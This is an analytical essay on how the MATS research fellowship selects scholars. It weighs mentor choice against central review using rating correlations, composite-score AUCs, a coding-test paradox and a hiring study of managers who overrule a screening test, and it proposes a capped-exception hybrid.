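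MATS argues that keeping ratings steady while cohorts grew was an improvement. This is reasonable for the growth between Winter 2024–25 and Summer 2025, but MATS has fewer ratings for Winter 2026 than for Summer 2025. Competition for places also hardly changed between Summer 2025 and Winter 2026, with about 14 completed applications per rated scholar in both cohorts.

In its overview, MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. But the average rating would also stay a little over 7 if scholars improved every year and mentors rated them against expectations that rose with them.

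It is also unclear what the ratings measure. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall factor accounts for between 60% and 69% of the variation in the four ratings, roughly what one would expect if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. Able people may also be good at several things, but a halo effect more easily explains why commitment to the mission correlates with the overall factor almost as strongly as technical skill does. A high rating may partly mean that the mentor enjoyed working with the scholar.

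Even perfect ratings couldn't show what happens without mentor choice, because streams chose their own scholars in all four cohorts. In Winter 2026, central reviewers only added scores to that process. Summer 2026 would be a better test of central screening, though mentors still made the final choice. That program ended in August, but as of early December 2026 MATS doesn't appear to have published mentors' ratings of those scholars.

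### Research plans and publications

MATS has some outcomes that don't depend on the mentor's opinion, such as the grades other people give scholars' research plans. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that MATS alumni graded that cohort's plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds correlations of +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 between reviewers' grades and mentors' ratings in the three cohorts from Winter 2024–25 to Winter 2026. With 72 to 98 scholars in each cohort, chance alone would often produce a correlation of 0.1 in either direction, so only the first figure hints at a relationship.

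The reviewers and mentors may be judging different things, since a mentor sees three months of work and a reviewer reads one document. MATS concludes that mentors' ratings are the cleaner measure, partly because the plan grades had almost no correlation with later publications. But in its analysis, MATS doesn't check whether mentors' ratings predict publications any better.

The plan grades can't show whether central review helped, because MATS changed the marking scheme in the same cohort. The average grade was 79.8 in Summer 2025 and 2.8 on a different scale in Winter 2026.

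Publications are easier to count consistently, but they take time. By May 2026, 14% of the Winter 2026 scholars had published something, compared with well over half of those from Summer 2024. Mentors also often help write the papers, so a good mentor can make a poor choice of scholar look better. Career outcomes have the same problem. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, 123 surveyed alumni mostly credited MATS with giving them connections and a stronger résumé, rather than new skills. A well-connected mentor can provide both, regardless of how well they chose the scholar.

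### Does the composite score work?

The composite score's AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants is inflated because MATS had already used the score to screen people out. Only 16% of the lowest fifth of applicants by composite reached the mentors, compared with nearly all of the top fifth. MATS's figures imply that the AUC across all applicants would have been about 0.68 even if mentors had chosen at random from the people they saw. Among the applicants who reached the mentors, the composite's actual AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for random choice. The composite therefore predicts mentors' choices, but much less well than 0.82 suggests.

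MATS recommended using the composite as a strict minimum, set at around the 30th to 40th percentile of the applicants who reach mentors. It said this wouldn't exclude anyone with a real chance, but its table doesn't support that. Streams ranked 32 of the 173 people in the lowest three tenths. A minimum at the 30th percentile would have removed 30% of the applicants and 25% of those whom mentors ranked, which is hardly better than removing 30% at random. Theory streams or Neel Nanda may have ranked some of the 32.

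The Megastream's five-hour engineering task comes closer to a fair test. Anthropic and OpenAI designed it independently of MATS's scoring, and everyone did the same task. According to MATS, the composite correlated only +0.05 with results among the 87 people who completed it, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.26.

All 87 had already passed both MATS's screening and the stream's own, so their composite scores were probably quite similar. If those scores were half as spread out as those of all applicants, the usual correction for restricted range would raise the correlation from +0.05 to about +0.09, and the top of the interval to nearly +0.5. The composite could therefore be anywhere from useless to fairly good at predicting this kind of work.

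The mathematics grade predicted task performance worse than the composite did. Applicants with higher mathematics grades were less likely to score above the median on the task, with an AUC of 0.34 and an interval of 0.23 to 0.46. This may be because strong mathematicians reached the shortlist despite weaker engineering. Ines might do badly on the task and still be the right scholar for Holm, because the task measures five hours of research engineering before the program starts and can't show who will do the best research.

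Application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in the three cohorts before Summer 2026, but these figures are too high. MATS appears to have used five pieces of information in the first cohort and nine in the other two, with only 55 to 67 scholars in each cohort. With so few scholars, random numbers in place of that information would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17%. The standard adjustment for this effect lowers the original figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

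Coding tests show why such results are hard to interpret. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that CodeSignal scores predicted admission fairly well in the same three cohorts (AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78), but their correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. MATS took this as strong evidence against using the test in selection. However, a useful test could produce the same pattern, because a mentor who accepts someone with a poor coding score has usually seen something else impressive. The low scorers who get in therefore tend to be strong in other ways.

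Medical training has a similar problem. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared applications with later performance in five emergency medicine training programs. They report that the factors used in selection did not correlate with how new doctors did. Their data also covered only people who had been good enough to get in.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers predict mentors' ratings better than simple automated measures do. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from human reviewers explained 16% of the variation in mentors' ratings in Summer 2025 and 18% in Winter 2026. A language model's counts of the skills each applicant knew, had applied or had mastered explained 5% and 6%, barely more than random numbers would. MATS calls the comparison unfair because the Summer 2026 system turned this kind of evidence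 into fuller grades, which MATS hadn't calculated for the earlier cohorts.

### Managers who overrule a test

Ordinary employers have much more data on a similar question. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The firms introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning. An algorithm based on how earlier workers had performed turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. Hiring managers saw the score but could still hire the people they preferred.

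The data covered about 266,000 hires, 91,000 of them made by 445 managers after testing began. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let Hoffman and colleagues separate its effect from general trends. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Retention mattered to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training, and the median worker left after 99 days.

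Hoffman and colleagues then studied what happened when managers overruled the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

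Managers who frequently overruled the test hired worse workers. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers stayed about 6% less time, even in comparisons between managers at the same location with similar applicants. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes, and not only because they had better information.

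This wasn't an experiment, and the data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because green applicants turned the job down. To check managers' judgment, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired before them was only 4%, and imprecisely estimated. Managers might also have been accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, but in the six firms with output data, exceptions weren't associated with higher output.

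### Why research mentoring may differ

A mentor probably risks less by overruling the composite than a manager did by overruling that test. The firms' algorithm was based on data about workers' performance in the same kind of job, whereas MATS chose the composite's weights by judgment and hasn't shown that they predict good research.

The work also differs from a fellowship's, because the firms' employees each did one simple task alone and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them. Hoffman and colleagues say that managers' private information may be worth more in skilled and complex work, and that discretion may help more when the manager and employee have to work well together. They cite research finding that reviewers' judgments of scientific grant proposals contained useful information that wasn't in CVs and other measures. When Holm reads a proposal from Ines, he is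 doing something closer to grant review than to the firms' hiring.

Mentors also see much more of how their choices turn out, but they don't make many. A manager in the study made about 200 hires after testing began, while a mentor may take two or three scholars in a cohort. With so few cases, a mentor would need many years to learn which signs of promise to trust. Mentors also rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done.

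### Mentor choice against central review

The best argument for mentor choice is that mentors know their fields. Interpretability mentors gave much more weight to mathematics than the composite does, and they presumably know what their projects need. But experts in a field aren't necessarily good at predicting who will do well in it, and the evidence from the coding test and from hiring shows how easily people can mistake expertise for skill at prediction.

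A mentor may also work harder for a scholar they chose, so the same scholar might do better with a mentor who chose them. A program would benefit from this even if its mentors were no better than its staff at spotting talent. MATS hasn't measured this effect, and couldn't easily do so while nearly every scholar has a mentor who chose them.

Different mentors also make different mistakes, so a program that relies on many of them is less likely to reject a whole type of researcher. This is a good reason to be careful with any central score whose validity is uncertain.

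Central review is more consistent because all applicants in a track face the same criteria. But this helps only if the criteria are good, and the evidence for the composite score is modest. Central review may work better if it relies less on judgment and more on records of past work. MATS found that reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications.

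Central review might also reduce favoritism towards well-connected applicants. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that a reference from an AI safety organization predicted being ranked more strongly than any other type of reference did. But MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* found that central review scores explained 18% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, with or without information about referees. Mentors may therefore rely on these references more than they should, though such a reference can also show relevant experience, which would be a fair reason to choose someone.

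There is little sign that centralization changed who got in. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* describes the Summer 2026 review as partially blinded, meaning reviewers didn't see some information about applicants. MATS found no dramatic change in outcomes by gender, and its data on race were too limited to conclude much from.

The clearest benefit of central review is that it saves mentors time. In Summer 2026, mentors read roughly half as many applications as they might have without it. The time saved could alone justify some screening, because a mentor who reads 200 applications carefully may choose better than one who skims 400.

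### Combining the two

A sensible hybrid would use central review to remove applicants who are very unlikely to suit any mentor, and let mentors choose from the rest. The hard part is deciding where to set the cutoff. The Summer 2026 figures suggest setting it low or basing it on a better measure than the composite.

The central screen itself could use different minimum scores for different research areas, rather than only offering them as advice to mentors, as MATS suggested. Applicants would pass if they met the minimum for at least one area they wanted to work in. Ines could then reach interpretability mentors because of her mathematics, even if she fell short of the standard for control and oversight.

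These scores would need a good target to predict. If MATS chose the weights that best predicted past rankings, it would build mentors' existing preferences into the screen, including any bad ones. It would also have little data, since interpretability streams ranked only 41 people in Summer 2026. Weights based on later research would be better, but MATS doesn't yet measure that research well enough. Until it does, the weights for each area should probably be simple and cautious.

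Using several kinds of evidence would also help. The research-taste test is a good candidate because its scores were almost unrelated to the composite. MATS found that adding part of the test to the composite raised the AUC by about 0.05, though the interval just about included zero. MATS has since moved the test into the central stage, which seems better than grading written materials alone because applicants have to show how they reason.

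Mentors could also be allowed a few exceptions to the central process. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit how often managers can overrule a test, rather than forbidding it or allowing it freely. In a fellowship, each mentor might be able to accept one or two applicants who had failed the central stage. The limit would encourage mentors to save their exceptions for applicants they knew something important about, such as Nanda's trainees, whose research he had already seen. Exceptions would be less useful to applicants whom no mentor knew, and they could favor people with connections. Mentors could reduce that risk by giving a written reason for each exception, based on the applicant's work.
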